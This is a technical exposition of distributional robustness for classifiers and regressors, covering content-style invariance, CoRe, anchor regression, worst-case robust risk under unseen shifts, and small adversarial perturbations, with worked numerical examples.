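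If the encoder's output still depends slightly on style, the guarantee weakens gradually. Let the classifier output a logit, the logarithm of the odds it gives to one of two classes, and suppose that no change of style moves the logit by more than $\varepsilon$. The logistic loss changes by no more than the logit does, so the worst-case style risk exceeds the ordinary risk by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a change of style can flip the predicted class only if the classifier originally gave each class a probability between about 47.5% and 52.5%. Knowing only that the logit moves by at most $\varepsilon$ on average is not enough for this bound.

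### Why no classifier can guarantee a lower risk

No classifier has a lower worst-case style risk than the best one built on content. This is a stronger result than invariance alone, since a classifier that always gives the same answer is also invariant.

Let $R^*$ be the lowest expected loss that any function of the content can achieve. Suppose that the adversary draws the style from some distribution $q$ without looking at the content or the label. The expected loss of an arbitrary classifier $k$, which may use style in any way, is then

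$$\int q(s)\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(y, k(f(c, s)))\big]\, ds \;\ge\; R^*.$$

For each fixed $s$, the expression $k(f(c, s))$ is a function of $c$ alone, so the inner expectation can't be less than $R^*$. Averaging over $s$ doesn't change this. The classifier on content reaches $R^*$, because $w$ can first undo $h$ and then apply the best function of $c$. (The doubly wrapped square from the theory of paired views would keep the invariance but might not reach $R^*$, because it is not invertible.)

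The adversary can use a single fixed style instead of a random one. In the shape world of the coloured digits, shape predicts the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. If the adversary paints every digit green, a classifier that relies on colour gives every digit the same answer and is right half the time. A classifier that combines shape and colour now has only shape to go on, so it can't do better than 75%.

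This argument doesn't require the label to be independent of style given content in the training data. If the label is independent in this way, style adds no information about it beyond what content provides, so the best classifier for images like those in training already ignores style, and the guarantee doesn't lower accuracy on them. The digits with flipped labels don't meet this condition, and ignoring colour lowers accuracy on images like those in training from 85% to 75%.

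### The same argument for observed features

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a similar result for regression. Their predictors are columns in a table, so no encoder has to find them. They assume that, given some subset $S^*$ of the columns, the target $Y$ has the same conditional distribution in every training task and in the test task. They also assume that this relation is linear:

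$$Y = \alpha^\top X_{S^*} + \epsilon,$$

where the noise $\epsilon$ is independent of $X_{S^*}$ and has the same distribution in every task. Their predictor uses the coefficients $\alpha$ for the columns in $S^*$ and zero for all others. By their Theorem 1, it minimises the largest expected squared error over all test distributions that share this conditional distribution, apart from a technical condition on densities.

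A nonlinear version in their appendix covers all continuous predictors. The proof uses the same adversary as above. Given any test distribution with density $q$, it constructs another with density

$$p(x, y) = q(x_{S^*}, y)\, q(x_N),$$

where $N$ contains the remaining columns. These columns now carry no information about the target, so a predictor that uses them can't beat the one that uses only $S^*$.

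Unlike the guarantee for content, this theorem holds even when the distribution of the invariant features changes. The predictor is then still optimal, but its risk may vary between tasks. In the linear case the risk stays constant, because the prediction error is always $\epsilon$. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that one cannot use the training data to test whether the invariance extends to the test task.

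Others have extended the result or interpreted it causally. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, explains that in linear models the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk uses the causal coefficients, as long as the changes don't affect the mechanism that generates the target. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) proves that the conditional probability of the label given the invariant features minimises the worst-case cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers.

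The worst case may never occur, so average performance matters too. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse an example with one extra column, $Z = \gamma Y + \eta$, where $\gamma$ differs randomly between tasks and $\eta$ is noise. If $\gamma$ averages zero, the invariant predictor does better on average over new tasks than ordinary regression on the pooled data. If the average is not zero, it still does better when $\gamma$ varies enough. On a real dataset about schools, the invariant predictor did no better than pooled regression, probably because the tasks were too similar.

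Sometimes the people a classifier makes predictions about act as adversaries. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) give the example of an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour. Customers can look up quotes and then choose a different colour, which lowers their premium but not their risk of a claim. The worst-case risk still bounds the insurer's loss, whatever the customers' goals.

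Kühne and colleagues tested such a game on the light tunnel described earlier. A simulated opponent could choose among up to 49 settings to lower the classifier's average prediction. The opponent strongly influenced only the classifier that used every sensor, which also had the largest error when many settings were available. A method that chose its features by testing for invariance across three training environments did at least as well as any other once the opponent could use a tenth of the settings.

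### When ignoring style gives up too much

The optimality argument fails if the adversary can't break the link between style and label. Suppose the adversary in the shape world can only vary how often colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90%. A classifier that uses only colour then guarantees 80% accuracy, while one that uses only shape guarantees 75%.

It can also fail when style affects evidence that the classifier needs. In an example adapted from Kühne and colleagues, a machine reports whether the loop of a digit is closed. The report is always correct for black ink but wrong 10% of the time for red ink. Closed and open loops are equally common, the adversary picks the ink, and the classifier sees only the report and the ink. Since the ink affects the report, a classifier that excludes everything affected by ink has no input left and must predict 50%. Its Brier score, the mean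 squared error of the predicted probability, is 0.25. A classifier that gives the reported answer a probability of 100% for black ink and 90% for red ink scores at most 0.09, whichever ink the adversary picks.

Kühne and colleagues prove that excluding such features is optimal if the adversary can intervene strongly enough to make them useless. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* that, in some causal models, a predictor that uses all the stable features has a higher worst-case risk than one that uses only some of them. Neither problem arises in the content–style model when the adversary can choose the style freely, because the image determines the content exactly and style has no effect on the content.

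Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a classifier that should predict whether readers will find a product review helpful without relying on the review's sentiment. But enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful, so a classifier that is fully invariant to sentiment has to give up some of this useful detail. They prove that the best invariant predictor doesn't always have the lowest worst-case risk. Under some further conditions, it does when the association between sentiment and the label is purely spurious, meaning that once one knows the sentiment and the part of the text that sentiment doesn't affect, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

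The same trade-off affects a recent application to language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score responses and may come to favour long ones whatever their quality. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) propose identifying the hidden variables that are independent of length and training the reward model only on these. By the argument above, its scores then don't depend on the variables tied to length. But if thorough answers tend to be long, thoroughness is not independent of length, so the method discards it too.

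Their theorem relies on a version of Kong and colleagues' domain variability assumption. They say that two values of the recorded attribute can be enough, but with continuous hidden variables, no finite number of values satisfies the assumption as stated. Their second theorem covers the case where nobody has recorded the unwanted attribute. It assumes that several people judge the responses, and it identifies the variables that all of them use, so length counts as content if every judge likes long answers.

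### Whether an invariant classifier exists

The guarantee would be useless if the only invariant classifiers were constant, and a theorem by Fawkes and Evans suggests that this is usually the case. They prove that in almost all causal models with only discrete variables, a function is invariant to changes in $Z$ only if it uses no variable that $Z$ affects (Proposition 4.6). Ink colour affects the pixels of a digit, so an invariant classifier that takes only those pixels as input would have to be constant.

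Exceptions do exist, and Fawkes and Evans give one. Let $Z$ and $N$ each be 0 or 1, and let

$$X = 2Z + N.$$

If $X$ is the brightness of a pixel, $Z$ the ink and $N$ the shape, changing the ink changes the brightness of every image. But it never changes whether the brightness is odd or even, and that parity reveals the shape.

A small change to the model removes the exception. Suppose that for 1% of images, switching the ink from 0 to 1 raises the brightness by 1 instead of 2. The switch can now raise a brightness of 0 to 1 or 2, and a brightness of 1 to 2 or 3. An exactly invariant function must give all four brightness levels the same value, so it is constant.

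The proof generalises this. For a fixed function, exact invariance is a polynomial equation in the probabilities of the unobserved noise. Such an equation holds either for all models or only for a set of models with measure zero. If the function uses a variable that $Z$ affects, Fawkes and Evans can construct a model in which changing $Z$ changes the function's value, so the equation cannot hold for all models. With discrete variables there are only finitely many functions, and a finite union of sets with measure zero also has measure zero.

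The content–style model is an exception because its mixing function is invertible and adds no noise. Each image comes from exactly one pair $(c, s)$, so $c$ is a function of the pixels, even though style affects all of them. Like the parity of $X$, this function combines the pixels in a way that cancels the effect of style. The model thus assumes the kind of exact structure that Fawkes and Evans show is rare among discrete models, and that assumption implies that an invariant classifier exists.

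Camera noise makes the assumption less secure. Suppose that $x = f(c, s) + n$, where the noise $n$ can take any value and stays the same when the style changes. An invariant classifier must then satisfy

$$k(x) = k(x + d), \qquad d = f(c, s') - f(c, s),$$

for every image $x$ and every possible change $d$. If recolouring only moves brightness from the red channel to the green one, the sum of the two channels never changes, so a classifier that uses the grey image is still invariant. But if the style also includes the brightness of the ink, and the digits have enough different shapes, the possible changes combine to give any change of the image at all. Only constant classifiers are then exactly invariant.

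This matters less in practice than it sounds, because both results concern exact invariance. In the model with the 1% exception, a classifier that uses odd and even brightness gives the same answer for 99% of images when the ink changes. With weak camera noise, a good shape classifier would change its answer only in rare borderline cases.

### Training directly on grouped photographs

An engineer can also train the classifier directly, without an encoder. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen do this with conditional variance regularization (CoRe), which penalizes the classifier for treating photographs of the same object differently. Some photographs must be grouped by object, but most can remain ungrouped. The method doesn't require information about which style variables changed or which domain each photograph came from.

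In their causal model, the label and the object's identity determine the core features, which play the role of content here. Style also depends on the label and the identity, but it varies randomly between photographs and outside interventions can shift it. Each group contains photographs with the same label and identity. If there are $n$ photographs in $m$ groups, counting each ungrouped photograph as its own group, CoRe minimises

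$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \ell(y_i, k_\theta(x_i)) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\,(V_1 + \dots + V_m),$$

where $V_j$ is the variance of the classifier's outputs within group $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that two photographs show the same person wearing glasses, and that their logits are 3 and 1. Both predictions are correct, but the pair still contributes a variance of 1 to the sum over groups. An ungrouped photograph contributes nothing.

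The penalty resembles the alignment loss for paired views, but it applies to the classifier's output. It needs no entropy term, because a constant output would predict the labels badly. But CoRe needs labels from the start, and the result is useful only for the task it was trained on.

### Arbitrarily strong shifts

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's first theorem concerns logistic regression on images in which style acts linearly:

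$$x = a(c) + Ws.$$

Here $a$ can be any smooth function of the core features $c$, the style $s$ has $q$ coordinates, and $W$ is a matrix of rank $q$. The theorem compares CoRe with pooled training, which ignores the groups. If the adversary can shift the style by any amount, the pooled classifier's worst-case loss is infinite with probability one. With an infinitely strong penalty, CoRe's worst-case loss approaches the lowest possible value as the amount of data grows.

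To see why, write the logit as

$$\theta^\top x = \theta^\top a(c) + \theta^\top W s.$$

Unless $\theta^\top W = 0$, an adversary can shift the style to push the logit arbitrarily far towards the wrong class, so the logistic loss is unbounded. Pooled training would avoid this only if the chance correlations between style and label in the training data cancelled exactly, which has probability zero when style is continuous.

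An infinite penalty forces the logits within each group to be equal. Photographs in a group have the same core features, so for any two of them

$$\theta^\top W (s_i - s_{i'}) = 0.$$

Once the groups contain $q$ linearly independent differences of style, this implies $\theta^\top W = 0$. The theorem therefore requires the groups to contain, in total, at least $q$ photographs beyond the first in each group, with probability approaching one. When $\theta^\top W = 0$, the problem reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the core features.

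The infinite loss overstates the weakness of pooled training, because real pixel values have a limited range. If a unit of style changes the logit by only 0.001, style must shift by 1,000 units to change the logit by 1. The linearity assumption is a more serious limitation. A uniform change in a photograph's brightness satisfies it, but a rotation does not, because it moves different pixels in different images.

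Two simulated examples test the method, one linear and one nonlinear. Each had 20,000 training points in the plane, of which 500 counted as grouped. In the linear example, style moved points along the direction $(1, -0.75)$, so the condition $\theta^\top W = 0$ means that $\theta_1 = 0.75\,\theta_2$. The pooled classifier made no errors on familiar data, but after a shift of style it misclassified every point of one class, giving an error of about 51%. In the nonlinear example, the distance from the origin determined the class and the angle was style. The pooled classifier had an error of about 58% after the shift. With a penalty weight of 1, CoRe had an error of about 0% in both examples.

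### Small shifts

The second theorem gives the penalty weight for a limited shift. Its version of the penalty uses the standard deviation of the loss within each group instead of the variance of the output. Let $\xi$ be the largest allowed average squared shift, measured relative to the natural variance of style within a group. For small shifts and little natural variation, the theorem states that

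$$\sup_{F \in \mathcal{F}_\xi} \mathbb{E}_F[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}_{F_0}[\ell] + \sqrt{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{sd}(\ell \mid \text{group})\big],$$

where $F_0$ is the training distribution. Minimising the worst-case loss is then approximately the same as training with CoRe and the weight $\lambda = \sqrt{\xi}$.

The one-dimensional case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the brightness of photographs within a group has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the loss rises by 0.2 per unit of brightness. The standard deviation of the loss is then about 0.1. A shift of half a natural standard deviation means $\xi = 0.25$. This shift changes the brightness by 0.25 and so raises the loss by 0.05, which equals $\sqrt{0.25} \times 0.1$.

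The formula needs a small correction. It holds if the limit applies to each group separately, but the definition of $\xi$ limits only the average shift over groups, so an adversary can concentrate the shift where it does the most harm. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.2 in half the groups and 0 in the rest. The formula adds $0.1\sqrt{\xi}$ to the loss, but an adversary who shifts only the sensitive groups can add about $0.14\sqrt{\xi}$. To cover this case, the penalty should use the square root of the average variance over groups.

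Nobody knows how large future shifts will be, so choosing $\lambda$ is partly a matter of judgment. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest choosing the largest weight that doesn't considerably raise the loss on ordinary validation data.

### Experiments with photographs

In the best-known experiment with CoRe, a network was trained to classify whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. The training images of people with glasses were compressed more heavily, which is barely visible, and the others were left unchanged. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it. The standard network's error was 2% on the first and 65% on the second. CoRe, with photographs grouped by person, had errors of 13% and 28%. The table adds three similar experiments.

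| Task | Style linked to the label | Standard, familiar | Standard, reversed or changed | CoRe, familiar | CoRe, reversed or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or none | Image quality | 2% | 65% | 13% | 28% |
| Man or woman | Wearing glasses | 2% | 39% | 6% | 24% |
| Adult or child (stick figures) | Movement | 3% | 41% | 4% | 9% |
| Horse or elephant | Colour | 24% | 52% | 30% | 30% |

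A classifier that used only core features would have the same error in both conditions. CoRe achieved this for the horses and elephants, but it raised the error on familiar images by six percentage points. In the other three tasks, CoRe's error rose between conditions, so those classifiers still used some style features.

The glasses experiment also shows how much the grouping matters. When each group contained two photographs of one person, which differed in pose, lighting and background as well as in quality, CoRe's error on the reversed images was 28%. The error fell to 13% when each group contained one photograph at two levels of compression. Adding the same copies to the standard network's training data without grouping them made almost no difference, because the copies still linked low quality with glasses.

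CoRe's error also depended on the mix of grouped photographs. When telling men from women, its error on the reversed images was 24% if half of the grouped photographs showed men and 36% if all of them did. Penalizing the variance within each class, without using identity, did no better than standard training on the reversed images.

These were small networks with five layers, so Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen repeated the task with features from Inception V3, a larger network already trained on other photographs. The standard classifier's error on the reversed images fell to 30%, and CoRe reduced it to 22%.

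## Finding the best achievable risk when some style changes were never seen

CoRe makes a classifier ignore a direction of style only if the grouped images vary in that direction. If the training digits vary in hue and new digits also vary in scanner grain, the guarantee covers hue but not grain. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, argue that new data usually vary in directions the training data did not, and calculate how low the worst-case risk can be in that case. They work with linear regression, where exact answers are possible.

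### Which models fit the training data

Each environment $e$, such as one batch of scans, supplies a vector of features $X_e$ and a number $Y_e$ to predict:

$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{*\top} X_e + \xi.$$

The shift $A_e$ differs between environments. The noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ have the same distribution in every environment and are independent of the shift, but they may be correlated with each other, so style can accompany the label without affecting it. Ordinary regression uses this correlation, so its coefficients differ from $\beta^*$. Environment 0 has no shift and serves as a reference.

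Comparing an environment with the reference reveals part of $\beta^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_eY_e] - \mathbb{E}[X_0Y_0] = \mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]\,\beta^*.$$

The learner can compute everything here except $\beta^*$, so it can solve for $\beta^*$ in every direction that shifts during training. Let $\beta^S$ be this known part of $\beta^*$. The data don't constrain $\beta^*$ in the remaining directions, because adding any vector $\alpha$ from those directions to $\beta^*$, and adjusting the noise to compensate, leaves the means and covariances of every training environment unchanged.

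At test time, the shift must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[AA^\top] \preceq \gamma M + \gamma' RR^\top,$$

which means that its mean square in any direction can't exceed the value on the right. The matrix $M$ describes the shifts seen in training, usually their average, and the columns of $R$ are the new directions. The numbers $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ set how strong each kind of shift may be.

If $\gamma' = 0$, the training data determine the worst-case risk of any predictor, even though part of $\beta^*$ is unknown. If $\gamma'$ is positive, each candidate $\alpha$ implies a different worst case, so the risk is only partially identified. Kostin and colleagues therefore take the highest risk over all models that fit the data and all permitted shifts. They call this the worst-case robust risk, and it is the lowest upper bound on the error that can be justified from the training data and the stated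 limits.

This risk would be infinite if $\alpha$ could be arbitrarily large, so the engineer must also supply a limit $C$ on the length of $\beta^*$. The unknown part then has length at most $C_{\ker} = \sqrt{C^2 - \|\beta^S\|^2}$, and the worst-case robust risk of a predictor $\beta$ is

$$R_0(\beta) + \gamma\,(\beta^S - \beta)^\top M (\beta^S - \beta) + \gamma'\big(C_{\ker} + \|R^\top\beta\|\big)^2.$$

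Here $R_0$ is the risk in the reference environment. The middle term penalises departures from $\beta^S$ in the directions already seen to shift. A shift in a new direction may move the true answer one way and the prediction the other, so the last term adds the two lengths before squaring.

### An example with hue and grain

Let $y$ be the part of a numerical score that a digit's shape does not explain, and let the features be hue and grain. In the reference environment, all three have mean 0 and variance 1. Hue and grain are uncorrelated, and each has covariance 0.5 with $y$.

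The training data include shifts in hue with a mean square of 1, but no shifts in grain. The average product of hue and score stays at 0.5 when the hue shifts, so the coefficient of hue in $\beta^*$ must be 0. With $C = 1$, the coefficient of grain could be anything from −1 to 1. For example, models with grain coefficients of 0 and −1 both fit the data perfectly. In the first, grain is correlated with the score but does not affect it. In the second, more grain lowers the score, but a covariance of 1.5 between the noise terms masks this effect in training.

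Suppose that the mean square of the hue shift may now reach 9, so $\gamma = 9$. A predictor with weights $b_1$ on hue and $b_2$ on grain has a worst-case robust risk of

$$1 - b_1 - b_2 + b_1^2 + b_2^2 + 9b_1^2 + \gamma'(1 + |b_2|)^2.$$

Ordinary regression on the pooled training data gives the weights 0.25 and 0.5. An invariant predictor drops hue, because its relation to the score is unstable, but keeps a weight of 0.5 on grain, whose relation to the score never changed in training. The minimax predictor, which minimises the expression above, puts 0.05 on hue and

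$$b_2 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{0.5 - \gamma'}{1 + \gamma'}\right)$$

on grain. The table gives the guaranteed risk for four limits on the mean square of the grain shift.

| Predictor | $\gamma' = 0$ | $\gamma' = 0.25$ | $\gamma' = 1$ | $\gamma' = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.13 | 1.69 | 3.38 | 10.13 |
| Invariant | 0.75 | 1.31 | 3.00 | 9.75 |
| Minimax | 0.73 | 1.18 | 1.98 | 4.98 |
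| Always predict 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

With no shift in grain, invariance lowers the guaranteed risk by a third compared with ordinary regression. At $\gamma' = 4$ it lowers the risk by only 4%, and always predicting 0 gives a much better guarantee than either method. The minimax predictor ignores grain once $\gamma'$ reaches 0.5, and then does only slightly better than always predicting 0 because hue is too unstable to be of much use.

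Even the minimax risk keeps growing with $\gamma'$, because the engineer doesn't know whether grain affects the score. If the engineer knew that grain was purely style, $C_{\ker}$ would be 0, and ignoring grain would guarantee a risk of 0.975 however much the grain shifted. The guarantee for classifiers built on content relies on this kind of knowledge.

### The lower bound and an estimator that reaches it

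In general, no predictor can have a worst-case robust risk below

$$\gamma' C_{\ker}^2 + \min_\beta \Big[R_0(\beta) + \gamma\,(\beta^S - \beta)^\top M(\beta^S - \beta)\Big].$$

When $\gamma'$ is large enough, Kostin and colleagues give the exact minimum, which has the same form but allows only predictors with $R^\top\beta = 0$. The best predictor then makes no use of the new directions. They prove this for $\gamma'$ above

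$$\frac{(\kappa + 1)\,\|RR^\top v\|}{C_{\ker}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of $\eta$, and $v$ is the covariance between the features and the noise in the model with $\alpha = 0$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example it gives a threshold of 1, although ignoring grain is already optimal at 0.5. Below the threshold the general bound can be loose: at $\gamma' = 0.25$ it gives 0.975, while the true minimum is 1.175.

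Very small unseen shifts hardly change the best predictor, which stays close to anchor regression, an existing method that penalises each environment's average error and protects only against shifts in directions seen in training. Kostin and colleagues express this as a limit of the minimum risk divided by $\gamma'$. That ratio diverges because the risk stays positive when $\gamma' = 0$, but their formula is correct for the rate at which the risk rises with $\gamma'$.

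To compute the minimax predictor from data, the engineer first compares the covariances of the environments to find the directions that shifted. Anchor regression with a very large penalty then gives an estimate of $\beta^S$. Next, the engineer chooses $C$, $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$, and either picks the new directions or lets $R$ cover every direction that didn't shift. The engineer then minimises the three-term formula, using the estimates in place of the true values. The result converges to the minimax predictor as the data grow if the estimates of the directions and of $\beta^S$ converge to their true values. Finding the shifted directions is the delicate step, because random variation makes every direction appear to shift a little.

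### Experiments with unseen shifts

Kostin and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated data with 15 features and seven environments, six of them shifted in random directions. When the test shifts stayed within those directions, the errors of anchor regression and the minimax estimator levelled off as the shifts grew, while the error of ordinary regression kept rising. The plotted errors ranged from roughly 0.5 to 1.25. When the test data also shifted in two new directions, every method's error rose steadily, reaching roughly 15 in the plots. The errors of anchor regression and ordinary regression rose much faster than that of the minimax estimator, which stayed close to the lower bound. The simulation gave the methods the true shift sizes, which an engineer wouldn't know.

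They also used measurements of gene activity in single cells. The task was to predict the activity of each of 28 target genes from the activity of three other genes. The training data combined 10,691 unaltered cells with 20 cells in which experimenters had suppressed one of the three predictor genes. In the test data, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from experiments that suppressed one of the other two predictor genes.

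Anchor regression and the related method DRIG, described below, did best when all the test cells came from the kind of experiment seen in training. At the other three proportions of unseen shifts, both did worse than ordinary regression. Their disadvantage relative to the minimax estimator grew with that proportion. The minimax estimator's error changed relatively little as the shifts became stronger. Average squared errors ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5. The tests used only one setting for the minimax estimator, $C_{\ker} = 1$, so they don't show how much a poor choice of $C_{\ker}$ would matter.

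In the hue and grain example, the invariant predictor always had a better guarantee than ordinary regression, so the example doesn't explain why invariance did worse on the gene data. Correlated features could explain it. If hue and grain have a correlation of 0.5 in the reference environment, ordinary regression puts a weight of 0.43 on grain, but the invariant predictor, which can't use hue, puts 0.5 on it. Removing one unstable feature makes the predictor rely more on another whose instability nobody has seen. With this correlation, ordinary regression has the better guarantee once $\gamma'$ exceeds about 0.6.

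### Bounded guarantees for nonlinear models

A linear model rarely fits images, but it might fit their hidden variables. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) uses this idea in a two-step method called CIRRL. In the first step, an autoencoder compresses each observation into a few numbers, and training encourages these numbers to be Gaussian within each environment. Under suitable conditions, such as a piecewise linear mixing function, the numbers equal the true hidden variables up to an invertible linear map and a constant shift.

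The second step fits a linear predictor to these numbers with DRIG, a method from *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) that protects against changes in variance as well as in the mean. With $R_e(b)$ as the risk in environment $e$ and $\omega_e$ as the environment's weight, it minimises

$$R_0(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e \big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big).$$

The unknown linear map doesn't hurt prediction, because a linear predictor can undo it. CIRRL keeps both content and style in the representation instead of separating them, and limits how much the prediction depends on whatever shifts.

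The guarantee covers shifts $v$ that act additively on the hidden variables and the label, if

$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq \gamma \sum_e \omega_e\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_e\delta_e^\top],$$

where $\delta_e$ is the shift in training environment $e$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ ignores every environment except the reference, and $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary regression on the pooled data. With $\gamma = 9$, the guarantee covers the typical training shift at three times its size. Raising $\gamma$ extends the protection to stronger shifts but makes the predictor less accurate when the shifts are weak.

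The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's error is $w^\top(\varepsilon + v)$ for some vector $w$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. A shift $v$ therefore adds $w^\top\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]w$ to the risk, and the largest permitted shift adds exactly the penalty in the objective. If the noise and the shifts have elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian, and the average shift meets a further condition, no other predictor, linear or not, has a lower worst-case risk. This is because the same largest shift is the worst one for every linear predictor, and the best predictor under that shift is linear in the hidden variables.

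Sola and colleagues tested CIRRL on simulated data with two hidden variables and ten observed ones. It did better than ordinary training and invariant risk minimization, but its error rose when $\gamma$ was too high for the actual shifts. In a second test, they predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, using test cells from experiments on other genes outside this set. CIRRL was generally the most accurate method, and its performance levelled off once $\gamma$ exceeded about 10. The gene experiments may have caused shifts absent from the training data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this result.

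CIRRL's guarantee has no equivalent of $\gamma'$, so it doesn't cover new directions. It is also for squared error on a numerical label that depends linearly on the hidden variables, so it doesn't apply to yes-or-no labels. Kostin and colleagues likewise leave classification to future work.

The method in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) needs only one training environment. It creates others by giving more weight to examples with certain predicted values, and penalises predictors whose error changes as a result. Combining this penalty with DRIG gave the lowest worst-case error in most of the paper's tests on gene data. But reweighting leaves the relation between each input and its label unchanged, so it can't show what would happen if grain stopped accompanying the label.

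### The price when nothing shifts

Protecting against shifts reduces accuracy when the shifts don't occur. In the hue and grain example, the lowest possible risk in the reference environment is 0.50. The risk there is 0.56 for pooled ordinary regression, 0.75 for the invariant predictor, and 0.95 for the minimax predictor that ignores grain.

In the shape world of the coloured digits, predicting from shape alone instead of using colour lowers accuracy from 85% to 75%. This loss brings no benefit if colour continues to agree with the label as often as it did in training.

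Whether it is worth giving up some accuracy to use shape instead of colour depends on how likely a shift is and how severe it would be. Suppose that with probability $p$ the agreement between colour and label falls from 85% to 10%. The colour rule's expected accuracy is then $85 - 75p$ percent, so shape is the better choice on average if $p$ is above about 13%. If the shift only lowered agreement to 50%, making colour uninformative, $p$ would have to exceed about 29%. If an adversary can choose the colours, these averages don't apply, and the classifier should use shape.

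### Choosing the protection level

For the directions seen in training, an engineer can use the training environments to choose a sensible $\gamma$. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, recalls that if the features, the label and the shifts are jointly Gaussian, each value of $\gamma$ in anchor regression minimises a particular quantile of the risk across environments. A $\gamma$ of about 2.7 minimises the 90th percentile, 3.8 the 95th and 6.6 the 99th. The engineer can therefore choose $\gamma$ by deciding what fraction of future environments the guarantee should cover, as long as future shifts resemble those in training.

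This works poorly when large shifts are rare. In Londschien's example, 90% of the training data shift by 1 in one direction and 10% shift by 3 in another. The mean square is 0.9 in both directions, so covering the rare shifts, whose square is 9, requires $\gamma = 10$. That reduces accuracy because it also protects against shifts of 3 in the common direction, which never occurred. Londschien's alternative penalises the average over only the worst 10% of the data and covers both kinds of shift with $\gamma = 1$. It still doesn't protect against shifts in directions absent from training.

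Small environments also limit how much protection a high $\gamma$ can provide, because random error in each environment's average looks like a shift. With 20 examples in each environment, setting $\gamma = 50$ in anchor regression has about the same effect as $\gamma = 14$ would with unlimited data, and no setting can have a greater effect than $\gamma = 20$ would with unlimited data.

The engineer can't estimate $\gamma'$ from the training data, but can estimate it from unlabelled images from the new setting. If the mean square of grain is 1.25 in these images and 1 in the reference environment, the shift has a mean square of 0.25, so $\gamma' = 0.25$. Without such images, the engineer has to judge how large a shift is plausible and whether protecting against it is worth the higher risk when there is no shift. In the example, protecting against $\gamma' = 1$ lowers the guaranteed risk from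 2.98 to 1.98 but raises the risk with no shift from 0.70 to 0.95. With CoRe, the engineer makes the corresponding choice by setting the penalty weight.

Collecting labelled images in which the grain varies may be better than either option. If these images showed that grain had no effect of its own on the score, the guaranteed risk at $\gamma' = 1$ would fall from 1.98 to 0.85, because the predictor could then safely give grain a small weight. Kostin and colleagues suggest using their formula to choose which direction to vary next, by finding the model that fits the existing data but under which the current predictor would do worst.

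## Testing the classifier against small adversarial perturbations

The guarantee for classifiers built on content covers changes of style, but not most norm-bounded perturbations, such as those within the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value, because they take an image off the data manifold. A classifier can therefore fail under a tiny perturbation even when its encoder recovers the content exactly.

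### Faint content

Suppose that an image consists of just two numbers,

$$x = (0.01c,\; s),$$

where the content $c$ is a standard normal variable and the label is whether $c$ is positive. The encoder $g(x) = 100x_1$ returns the content exactly and ignores the style. But changing $x_1$ by 0.01 shifts its output by a full unit. An attacker who may change each number by 0.01 can therefore fool the classifier whenever $c$ is between −1 and 1, and accuracy falls from 100% to 32%.

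A better encoder would not help, because the altered image is exactly $f(c + 1, s)$, the genuine image of different content. The same could happen in medical imaging. If a tumour brightens a patch of tissue by 5 levels out of 255, an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8 levels can erase it.

Style can be the safer feature here, as ink colour is under the 8/255 limit. If $s$ is 1 or −1 and its sign matches that of $c$ for 90% of images, a classifier that uses only $s$ keeps its 90% accuracy under the attack.

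### Directions that the data never use

Now let the content be easy to see, but add a third number that is zero in every image: $x = (c, s, 0)$. The encoder

$$g(x) = x_1 + 100x_3$$

recovers the content perfectly on all the data. Yet changing $x_3$ by 0.01 shifts its output by one. The encoder $g(x) = x_1$ has the same training loss but would move by at most 0.01 under the same attack.

Ordinary training can easily produce an encoder of the bad kind. When gradient descent trains a linear encoder, the update to each weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If that input is always zero, the weight keeps its random starting value. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that 3,000 of them never varied and that each had a leftover weight of 0.02 or −0.02. An attacker who changed each by 8/255, with the sign that did the most harm, would move the output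 by

$$3000 \times 0.02 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.9.$$

Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.03, because the contributions mostly cancel. A test with random noise would therefore miss the problem. Real photographs vary at least slightly in every direction, so the data do constrain the leftover weights, but only weakly. Engineers often limit these weights further by penalising large ones.

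### Rare failures

Training also never brings the alignment loss exactly to zero. If the average squared disagreement between two views is 0.0001, then at most 1% of pairs disagree by 0.1 or more, and at most 0.01% by 1 or more. These bounds apply to pairs drawn at random, not to pairs chosen by an adversary.

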